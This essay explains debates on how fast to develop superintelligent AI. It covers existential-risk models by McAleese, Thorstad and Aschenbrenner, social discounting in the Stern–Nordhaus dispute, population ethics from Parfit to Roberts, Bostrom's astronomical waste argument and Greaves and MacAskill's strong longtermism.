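Waiting longer to build superintelligent AI gives researchers more time to make the transition safe, but it also prolongs exposure to recurring dangers that such an AI might end. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would cut this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes add about 0.0001 points a year. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile unless other dangers add more than a point a year.

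Toby Ord's estimates suggest that they add much less. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six and the risk from AI at about one in ten. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The case for waiting then depends mainly on McAleese's guess that safety research makes steady progress, and McAleese calls his own figures very uncertain.

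### The time of perils

Ord thinks the present danger is unusual. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they gain the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Preventing a catastrophe this century would then protect an enormously long future, and many philosophers conclude that hardly anything could matter more.

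Thorstad challenges that conclusion in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that the risk is high and that future lives count, and asks what follows if the risk stays high. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v, and that the chance of extinction in each century is r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

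v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the expected future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The benefit is therefore

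f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk gains the same amount whether r is large or small. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century, because the next century would be as dangerous as before.

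If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century from now on would gain only about 0.56 centuries' worth of value. The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 4.5 centuries like today's when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Prevention is worth less at the higher risk because humanity probably won't survive to see the best centuries.

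The time of perils changes the result much more. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a lower level q for good. Once humanity is safe, its expected future is worth S = v(1 − q)/q. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds f × v. The second part is the improvement in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in a 20% risk. Most of the figures are Thorstad's, and the column for a single dangerous century follows from his formula.

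| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1 centuries. The value is therefore enormous only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

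If AI is a one-off danger that will pass within this century, the first column applies, and the gain is f × r × v/q. A higher risk now then makes prevention more valuable, the reverse of what happens when the danger lasts for many centuries. The value of prevention therefore depends heavily on whether anything will make the risk fall.

Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague. He estimates that uniting the large nations would make the population each government looks after at most twenty times larger, whereas the risk has to fall by a factor of at least 200, from 20% to 0.1% or less. Others hope that settling other planets will make humanity safe. That would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in ten thousand per century. A group able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered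 virus could probably get it to Mars too.

*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that manages every risk. This omission matters because many people who worry about AI have that outcome in mind. Such an authority would also bring back the problem of lock-in, since the power to prevent every future catastrophe would probably also let it prevent any change of government.

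Thorstad's model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so it leaves out outcomes in which people survive under a permanent tyranny. This omission matters less than it seems to if the risk stays constant, because the tyranny then comes eventually whatever people do now, and preventing it this century only adds some good time before it.

Prevention is still important. Halving this century's risk would be worth half a century of life for everyone on Earth, and Thorstad allows that the benefits to people alive today may alone be enough to justify some precautions.

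### Could faster growth make the future safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner has also made an economic argument that the danger will pass, in a 2020 model he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. As people get richer, each further purchase adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising while a country industrialises and falling once its people are rich enough to care about it.

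*High risk, low reward* goes through the 2020 version. One part of the workforce produces consumer goods, C, and the other produces safety, H. Each part becomes more productive as its technology improves. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ sets the overall level of danger, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner proves that if society divides its workers in the best possible way, the risk can rise for a while, perhaps for centuries, and then fall towards zero. This gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Two conditions are needed. The benefit of extra consumption has to shrink quickly enough as people get richer, and ε must not be much larger than β.

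Faster growth can help in such a world because the danger depends on how far the economy has developed, not on the date. Faster growth brings the dangerous stage closer but also shortens it. In a simple example, development has 100 stages, each of which takes a year at today's pace. The risk is 0.1% a year during the first 50 stages, 0.3% a year during the next 50, and zero after that. At today's pace, the risk is 1% over the first decade and 18% in total. If development goes ten times as fast, all 100 stages pass within the first decade. The risk over that decade doubles to 2%, but the total risk also becomes 2%, down from 18%.

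This holds only if the danger builds up over time. Suppose instead that each new stage brings an invention that could be fatal as soon as it exists, with the same probabilities as before. Moving through the stages faster then leaves the total risk unchanged but brings it forward.

| Source of the danger | Pace of development | Risk in first 10 years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year spent at a dangerous stage | Today's | 1% | 18% |
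| Each year spent at a dangerous stage | Ten times faster | 2% | 2% |
| Each new invention | Today's | 1% | 18% |
| Each new invention | Ten times faster | 18% | 18% |

If superintelligent AI is a one-off danger, it belongs in the lower half of the table. Acceleration would then move the risk from later generations to people alive today without making anyone safer overall.

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the time of perils, but has several doubts about it. Consumption drives the risk in the model, which makes sense for climate change. But the people most worried about extinction fear engineered viruses and uncontrolled AI, which come from new technology whether or not people consume more. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technology that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, so Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea.

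Thorstad also doubts that society would divide its workers in the best possible way. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent a global catastrophe, so each has a reason to let others pay. Politicians who face an election in two years also gain little from protecting people in 2200.

Rapid acceleration makes this last doubt more serious. In the example above, the danger ended after 100 stages because safety had caught up by then. Suppose governments instead need 100 years to catch up, however fast technology moves. At ten times today's pace, the world would spend five years at the lower risk and the remaining 95 at the higher one. The total risk would be 25%, compared with 18% without the acceleration.

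## Discounting the future

The comparison of slow and fast development added up the risk over a century, so it treated a catastrophe in 2115 as equal to one next year. But when government officials decide whether to build a flood barrier or tax carbon, they usually mark down future benefits by a few percent for each year of delay. If they discounted human lives at 3% a year, ten billion people living five centuries from now would matter about as much as 4,000 people today.

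### The Ramsey formula

Suppose a government can take some goods from people now and invest them, so that people have more goods later. The social discount rate, r, is the lowest yearly return that makes this worthwhile. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives it from the aim of making total wellbeing over time as large as possible. The result is a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

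r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing loses weight only because it comes later. If δ is zero, a happy year in 2200 counts as much as an equally happy year in 2026.

The second term reflects how rich people will be. Consumption per person grows at the yearly rate g, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra $100 does twice as much good for someone living on $20,000 as for someone living on $40,000. If η is 2, it does four times as much. The economist Anthony Atkinson suggested that people could find their own η by asking how much of the money they would accept losing in a transfer from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000. Someone who would accept losing at most 60% has an η of 1.

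With growth of 2% a year and an η of 1, extra goods lose 2% of their weight every year even if δ is zero. After a century people would be about seven times richer, so another $100 would do them about a seventh as much good. This is a reason to discount goods but not wellbeing, because the goods lose weight only by adding less to wellbeing. A year of severe pain is just as bad for a rich person as for a poor one, so only δ could justify giving it less weight in 2126.

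### What a few percent can do

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit keeps 74% of its weight after 10 years, 5% after 100 years and less than a millionth after 500. Discounting therefore hardly reduces the value of preventing a disaster this decade, but leaves almost no value in preventing one five centuries away. Lower rates have the same effect over longer periods. At 1%, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for about a third of one person's welfare today.

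Discounting also changes how much of the loss from a near-term disaster falls on people alive today. Suppose that humanity died out now, that it would otherwise have lasted indefinitely with a constant population and standard of living, and that the future lives this prevents count as a loss. If people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live, they account for a share δ / (δ + 2.5%) of the total discounted loss, where δ is the annual discount rate.

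| Yearly discount on wellbeing | Weight after 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | Share of the loss from extinction now that falls on living people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 4% |
| 1% | 91% | 37% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | 0.00004% | 55% |

At a discount rate of 3%, people alive today account for most of the value of preventing extinction, but at 0.1% they account for only a small part of it, even if the disaster would happen tomorrow.

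### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government and called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. Most earlier economic models had recommended modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. The Yale economist William Nordhaus argued in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's conclusion depended on a δ of almost zero. Greaves lists the figures Stern used and those Nordhaus published in 2008.

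| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% |

Preventing a million dollars of damage 100 years from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $7,600 at Nordhaus's.

The difference in δ accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the rates. But δ matters much more when the damage grows with the economy. If climate change destroys a fixed share of output, the loss in dollars grows at the rate g. With an η of 1, the discount rate on goods is δ + g, so the growth cancels out and the loss is in effect discounted at δ alone.

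Nordhaus imagines that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of the world's current yearly consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He called this absurd. With a δ of 1% and everything else unchanged, the justified payment would be about a sixtieth of that. Stern's defenders could reply that the damage never ends, and that a very small yearly loss adds up to a large one over a thousand years. But the example shows why people should check what a value of δ implies before they adopt it.

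Nordhaus also wanted the discount rate to match the returns people earn on investments. If other investments return 5% a year, they could leave future people richer than spending the same money on preventing climate damage at a return of 1.4%. Greaves points out that the Ramsey formula and market returns address different questions. The formula can show that preventing the damage is better than consuming the money now, while market returns can show that some other investment would be better still. The comparison with other investments doesn't work for human extinction, because a larger investment fund can't compensate people if nobody is left to spend it.

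### What the experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked economists who had published on discounting what rates an international organisation should use for projects with effects over more than a century. They analysed 197 replies. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, because a minority recommended much higher figures, up to 8%. About 38% gave a value between zero and Stern's 0.1%.

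The economists agreed more closely about the overall discount rate. The median recommendation was 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Most didn't get their answer from the Ramsey formula. Their own figures for δ, η and g implied a mean rate of 3.48%, but the mean rate they recommended was 2.27%. Economists who mentioned uncertainty, or the growing scarcity of natural goods, tended to recommend lower rates.

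In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 gave any numbers. Their median δ was zero, but their mean overall rate was also 2.27%.

This agreement resolves little of the dispute about AI, because the experts were choosing a rate for goods and most expected future people to be richer. Someone with a δ of zero and someone with a δ of 1% can both recommend a 2% discount rate for a flood barrier. But if they apply only δ to lives, the first counts a death in 2526 in full, while the second counts it as less than a hundredth of a death today.

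### The case for counting later wellbeing equally

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible", on grounds of impartiality, to give later people's wellbeing less weight. Curing a headache does the same good on any date if the pain and the person are the same.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit tests discounting on a serious harm, accidental deaths from escaped radiation. A leak of nuclear waste in 500 years would kill people just as a leak today would. But at a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing one death now would take priority over preventing two and a half million deaths then.

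The economist Tyler Cowen, who also wrote with Parfit against discounting, has a different argument. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with no effect on anyone else's wellbeing. The later life is better for Sarah and worse for nobody, yet a positive δ can rank it as the worse outcome. This happens when discounting reduces the weight given to her happiness by more than her happiness increases.

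A positive δ also has odd implications for the past. If a rate of only 1% a year applied throughout history, a death 2,000 years ago would count more than 400 million times as much as a death today. People could avoid this by discounting the future but not the past, but then their judgements would change as time passed, even if they learned nothing new. Greaves illustrates this with Ben, who discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday both days count equally for him, so he regrets his choice, as he could have predicted on Monday. Such regret is less serious than making plans that one knows one will abandon. Still, a government that neglected a danger in 2100 because it was far away could predict that its successors would reject its reasoning.

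### The case for a positive rate

Some philosophers and economists think it is morally permissible for people to care more about those who are close to them. Parents may put their own children before strangers, so perhaps a generation may put itself and its children before people in 2500. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* suggests that moral philosophers have settled on a δ of zero partly because they overlooked such ties. It also discusses Parfit's objection that special ties don't justify discounting grave harms. For example, a mother may buy a bicycle for her son and not for a stranger's son, but she may not poison the stranger's son to save money.

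Special ties also fit a constant yearly discount badly. People may feel closer to their grandchildren than to descendants ten generations later, but the tie is unlikely to keep weakening at the same rate between the fortieth generation and the fiftieth, since both consist of strangers. Special ties might justify giving all distant people a somewhat lower weight, but a weight of one millionth needs another justification.

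A second argument is that a δ of zero would require people today to sacrifice too much. Investments grow, so a small sacrifice now can bring much larger benefits to many later generations. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, impartial people would have to save more than two-thirds of their income for the benefit of people richer than themselves.

The result depends heavily on η. In the simplest growth models with a δ of zero, the best share of income to save is 1/η, which is two-thirds if η is 1.5 but a third if η is 3. People who care more about the difference between rich and poor should therefore save less for rich descendants, without treating later wellbeing as less important. Cowen and Parfit also reply that two people's wellbeing can be equally valuable even if nobody has a duty to maximize total wellbeing. A limit on how much people must sacrifice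 would address Arrow's worry more directly than a discount would, and people would still be free to make heavy sacrifices when the danger was grave enough.

There is also a technical argument for a positive δ. If humanity could last for ever, total wellbeing might be infinite, and we couldn't compare infinite futures by adding up the wellbeing in each. A positive δ usually makes the sum finite. But the economist Partha Dasgupta points out that any positive rate will do this, however small, so the argument doesn't support choosing 1% over a trillionth of a percent.

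Others argue that because citizens are impatient, a democratic government should perhaps be impatient on their behalf. But people's actual impatience is a poor guide to policy. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments that puts the average discount rate at about 33% a year. At that rate, a benefit would lose 94% of its weight within ten years, and hardly any school or railway would be worth building. The experiments also measure how people trade off rewards for themselves. Preferring to get one's own money sooner doesn't show that other people's deaths matter less when they happen later, and the people who would be harmed in 2200 can't vote on today's policies.

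### Uncertainty about survival

Nesje and colleagues found that the reason both economists and philosophers gave most often for a positive rate is that there may be nobody left to enjoy the benefit. Stern based his 0.1% rate on this reason alone, though Nordhaus thought he had justified the figure only vaguely. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on similar grounds and concludes that it will usually be lower than a rate based on people's observed behaviour.

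Strictly speaking, this discount reflects uncertainty rather than pure time preference. A benefit in 2200 counts for less because it might never happen, but if it does happen, it is as good as the same benefit today.

The size of the discount depends on the risk. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century equals about 0.18% a year. One economist in the survey suggested 0.2%. If Ord's figure applied to every century, a benefit 500 years away would keep 40% of its weight, whereas at a 3% discount rate it would keep less than a millionth.

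A constant discount rate also misrepresents a one-off danger. Suppose that the arrival of superintelligent AI carries a 10% risk of extinction in 2035, and that nothing else threatens humanity. Benefits before 2035 then keep their full weight, and later benefits keep 90%, whether they come in 2036 or 2536. Converting the same 10% into a yearly rate of about 1% would leave benefits 500 years away with less than 1% of their weight.

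People who are unsure about the yearly risk of extinction should give the distant future more weight than their average estimate of that risk suggests. Someone might think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year. Humanity has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years at 0.01% and almost none at 1%, so the overall chance is about 45%. Using the average risk of about 0.5% a year wrongly gives a chance of only 0.6%, because it averages the yearly risks instead of the chances of survival.

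The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about discount rates in general works the same way. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, averaging the two weights gives an effective rate of about 2.8% over ten years, but 1.1% over 500 years. The economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural method gives a rate that rises over time instead. Greaves thinks neither method follows in general from the aim of increasing expected wellbeing. The disagreement between Weitzman and Gollier doesn't affect the survival example, because the rules of probability require averaging the chances there.

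### What very fast growth would change

If AI raised the growth of consumption per person to 20% a year, people would be about six times richer after ten years. With an η of 1 and a δ of zero, the discount rate on goods would also be 20%, so it would be worth giving up at most about $16 now to provide $100 of extra goods in 2036. Saving more for 2036 would transfer goods from poorer people to richer ones.

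None of this makes a life in 2036 less valuable. Someone with six times today's income has at least as much to lose by dying, and could pay at least six times as many dollars for the same reduction in risk. If the dollar value of saving a life grows by 20% a year and the discount rate is also 20%, the growth and the discounting cancel, as they do for climate damage that grows with output. Officials who applied the 20% discount rate to today's dollar value of a life would count a death in 2036 as about a sixth of a death, because they would have accounted for growth only in the discount rate.

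Fast growth can still affect when people should pay for safety. The richer people of 2050 could more easily pay for defences against a danger in 2080, but waiting for that wealth would not help against a danger in 2035.

The formula also relies on average consumption. As Greaves notes, the standard model assumes that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount. If AI made the owners of computing power enormously rich while wages collapsed, average consumption would rise even though most people became poorer. For those people, g would be negative, so with a δ of zero, extra goods would be worth more to them later than now, strengthening the case for saving on their behalf.

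### Does admitting the danger make people less willing to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner argue that extinction risk has a perverse effect on people who take it seriously. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly chance of human extinction. A purely selfish person gives a benefit one year from now a weight of

(1 − M)(1 − m)

because either event would prevent that person from enjoying it.

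People who care about their descendants as much as themselves are more patient. In a stable population, births replace deaths, so family members can enjoy the benefits of a sacrifice even after the person who made it has died. This raises the weight on the future to 1 − M. No number of children can offset extinction, because it would kill them too.

If such people revise M from 0.1% to 1%, the weight of a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% to 61%, so they have less reason to invest in anything whose benefits come slowly. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. Less prevention makes extinction more likely, which makes people even more impatient.

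They allow one exception, for cases in which people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. This is a large exception, because it covers measures meant to prevent extinction. A higher M makes the benefits of a dam or a pension fund less certain, since neither changes M. But a measure that prevents extinction lowers M, and can lower it by more when the risk is high.

Growiec and Prettner say that governments currently behave as if M were close to zero. If M were exactly zero, preventing extinction would be worthless, so admitting that some risk exists can only strengthen the case for prevention.

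The effect of moving from a moderate estimate to a high one is less obvious. Suppose a measure would permanently halve M, and each year of life is equally good. If the discounts for death, extinction and time preference add up to a yearly rate x, the future is worth about 1/x years, and the benefit of the measure is the increase in that figure.

| Whose future counts | Gain from halving a 0.1% yearly risk | Gain from halving a 1% yearly risk |
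|---|---|---|
| Only one's own, with 40 years left on average | 0.75 years | 4.8 years |
| All generations, with a δ of 1% | 4.3 years | 17 years |
| All generations, with a δ of zero | 1,000 years | 100 years |

The paradox appears only in the last row, for people who count all generations equally and expect the danger to last forever. As in Thorstad's model, a high permanent risk leaves less of a future to save. Even so, a gain of 100 years of human existence is a strong incentive. If the danger is a one-off, the paradox doesn't appear in this row either.

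A higher risk of extinction makes selfish people more impatient about their savings. But contrary to what the paradox predicts, it also gives them more to gain from reducing the risk, as long as M is not much higher than their ordinary chance of dying.

The argument is stronger when the people deciding can't change the risk. A single family or small country has almost no influence on M. If its members expect extinction, they may reasonably spend their savings and cut back on long-term projects, though each of them would still gain if everyone paid for prevention together. A higher risk also makes slow prevention less likely to be ready in time. A safety programme that takes 50 years to work has a 95% chance if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but only a 61% chance if the risk is 1%.

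Growiec and Prettner want binding international agreements, including coordination on AI safety, to counter this short-sightedness. They also suspect that people will act on warnings only if the warnings come with a measure they believe will work, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities.

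## Whether people not yet born count

People who don't discount future wellbeing can still disagree about whether it would be bad if nobody were alive in 2300. Some think an empty world would harm nobody, because people who never exist can't miss anything. Conversely, a person could discount wellbeing at 3% a year and still think that every extra happy life makes the world a little better.

Thorstad's arithmetic and the last row of the table on halving extinction risk both counted unlived future years as a loss. For people who don't count those years, preventing extinction loses most of its value.

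### Two ways of counting people

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only in how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the underlying intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. On an impersonal view, additional good lives count as a gain, whoever lives them. The simplest impersonal view is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.

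The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) sets each living person's wellbeing at 8 without the pill and 10 with it, and assumes that each later person would have had 10. On a person-affecting view, everyone should take the pill because it benefits everyone who exists. On the total view, the pill gains 2 points per living person and loses 10 per future person, so it does more harm than good if it prevents the existence of more than one future person for every five people alive.

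The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. He thinks taking the pill would make things worse, and that the reason must lie in how it affects the people who would never get to live. Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits whoever gets it. But she thinks a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. She says people don't have to have children, but if they do, they should make things better for those children rather than worse. Other things being equal, she thinks extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

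A post on Karnofsky's blog, *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, describes an imaginary gathering of everyone who exists or ever could exist. More than 99.999% of them are potential people. In this scenario, someone can either prevent 10,000 early deaths or cut extinction risk by one part in 100 million, which would help about 100 million potential people. The scenario assumes what Roberts denies, because it treats potential people as if they were already waiting and could be let down.

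### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would see it the other way round.

With today's population of 8.3 billion, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and extinction would add another 83 million deaths. If only these deaths count, going from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a deliberately low estimate of 100 trillion future lives. If those lives count equally and the survivors of the 99% war would eventually recover, going from that war to extinction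 loses about 12,000 times as many lives as going from peace to the war.

Parfit gave two reasons for his view. The first is the lost happiness, which classical utilitarians would regret. The second is for people who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and moral progress. Parfit expected the highest achievements in all three to come in future centuries. He noted that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. People with a person-affecting view can share a little of the second concern, since extinction would be worse for the last generation if it also ruined projects they had hoped others would continue, but hardly 12,000 times worse.

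The British Psychological Society describes a study that put versions of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 Britons. One group considered a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of 99%, and fewer than a quarter of them thought the step from there to extinction was the greater difference. So Parfit was right about what most people think, but the result doesn't show that they are mistaken.

### People who owe their lives to a bad policy

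Person-affecting views seem to fit ordinary morality except when a policy changes who is born. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, someone else would have been born. A large change in energy, work or technology alters when people meet and have children, and after a few generations the population consists of different people than it would have without the change.

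Parfit called the result the non-identity problem. Suppose governments accelerate AI recklessly, and in 2300 people live under a permanent tyranny. Their lives are hard but still worth living. If governments had been careful, different people would have been alive in 2300, and they would have been much happier. The victims of the tyranny can't say that care would have made them better off, because in that case they would never have existed. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for someone, it is hard to say why the recklessness was wrong.

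Parfit thought there must be an objection to such policies, and that it had to be impersonal, based on the quality and quantity of lives rather than on harm to particular people. He was uneasy about publicising this because he thought officials choosing a nuclear energy policy would be more likely to decide well if they falsely believed that a risky policy would be worse for the people it later killed.

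Impersonal principles also have problems. On the total view, a population of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each is worse than one of two trillion with a wellbeing of 1 each, because the second total is twice as large. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid it and also solve the non-identity problem, but admitted that he hadn't found one.

Some philosophers modify the person-affecting view instead. A "wide" version matches each person in one outcome with a person in the other, even if they are different individuals, and compares how well off they are. On this version, the tyranny is the worse future. A "narrow" version compares only how well off the same individuals are in each outcome, so it can't rank the two futures. Greaves and MacAskill consider this reason enough to reject it.

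The problem also doesn't apply to every distant harm. Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. Checking the tank would hardly have changed who was born, so the victims would have lived anyway, and the technician harmed them in the ordinary sense. A hidden fault in an AI system that runs a dam in 2300 could harm people in the same way. But the problem does apply to a decision about how fast the whole world develops AI, because that decision would change who is born.

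### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would only suffer, but few think it is wrong not to have a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry.

McMahan challenges the two beliefs that a child's future misery is a reason against creating the child and that its future happiness is no reason in favour. He argues that if the misery is a reason against, then by the same reasoning the happiness is a reason in favour. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where things go badly for it, so there is someone whose loss counts, whereas the happy child misses out only in a world where it never exists. Her reply makes the two beliefs consistent, but it probably won't persuade anyone who already thinks that an unlived happy life is a loss, since she excludes that loss.

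The asymmetry is awkward when applied to the whole future. Suppose the future would contain ten billion happy lives and a million miserable ones. If the misery counts against creating these people and the happiness counts for nothing, it would be better if none of them ever lived. To avoid welcoming extinction, defenders of the asymmetry have to let happy lives make up for miserable ones, even if happy lives alone give no reason to create people.

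### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument of 2003 takes the total view and asks how fast humanity should develop technology. It has five premises:

1. An advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars.
2. Each star could support about ten billion people.
3. Their lives would be worth living.
4. Good lives add value however many there already are, and whenever people live them.
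5. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could delay settlement by years or decades at most.

Bostrom calculates from the first four premises that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. This seems to support developing technology as fast as possible.

The fifth premise reverses the conclusion, because a delay loses only a little of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the future would last a billion years, each equally good, then one percent of it is worth ten million years. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or more if the future is longer. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

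Some critics doubt that humans will ever reach other stars. This weakens the first half of the argument more than the second, because the number of stars cancels out when safety is compared with delay. That comparison depends on how long the future lasts. If humanity lasted a billion years on Earth alone, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of ten million years. But with a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, as in Thorstad's example, the expected future lasts about 400 years, and one percentage point is worth a delay of only about four years.

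Bostrom saw that the conclusion also depends on the total view. He wrote that on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, which would be a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease but would not outweigh everything else. If new technology could also help people alive today live far longer, someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, a tradeoff he examines in his 2026 paper.

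### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill want a conclusion that survives more doubts. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as roughly everything after the next hundred years.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" first estimates how much good money can do now. Bednets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. To do more good than this, spending on the far future must have an effect that doesn't fade. The paper therefore considers "persistent states", conditions that would last extremely long once the world entered them, such as extinction or permanent rule by an AI system. Even a small change in the chance of entering such a state could affect an enormous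 number of lives.

The table gives their estimates of the future lives that $100 would save, or of benefits of equal value.

| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate of future lives, only spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets. The estimate for AI safety is also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates.

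AI also matters to Greaves and MacAskill's argument because it could affect how well future people live. Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that philosophers dispute whether it is good to add happy lives, so Greaves and MacAskill also appeal to improving lives in a large future population that will exist either way. Under a lasting tyranny, billions of people would still live, but badly, and one doesn't need to accept the total view to want their lives to go better. But mostly different people would exist without the tyranny, so the non-identity problem returns, and the argument still needs at least a wide person-affecting view.

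### Can anyone predict effects that distant?

Even a trip to the shops can change who is born centuries later, for better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out when people compare the expected results of their choices, because nobody has reason to expect the effects to be good rather than bad.

More seriously, people may be missing the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who wouldn't have thought of promoting science and might have tried to secure a good future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. Similarly, donors today who pay for safety research inside an AI company might also help the company build dangerous systems sooner.

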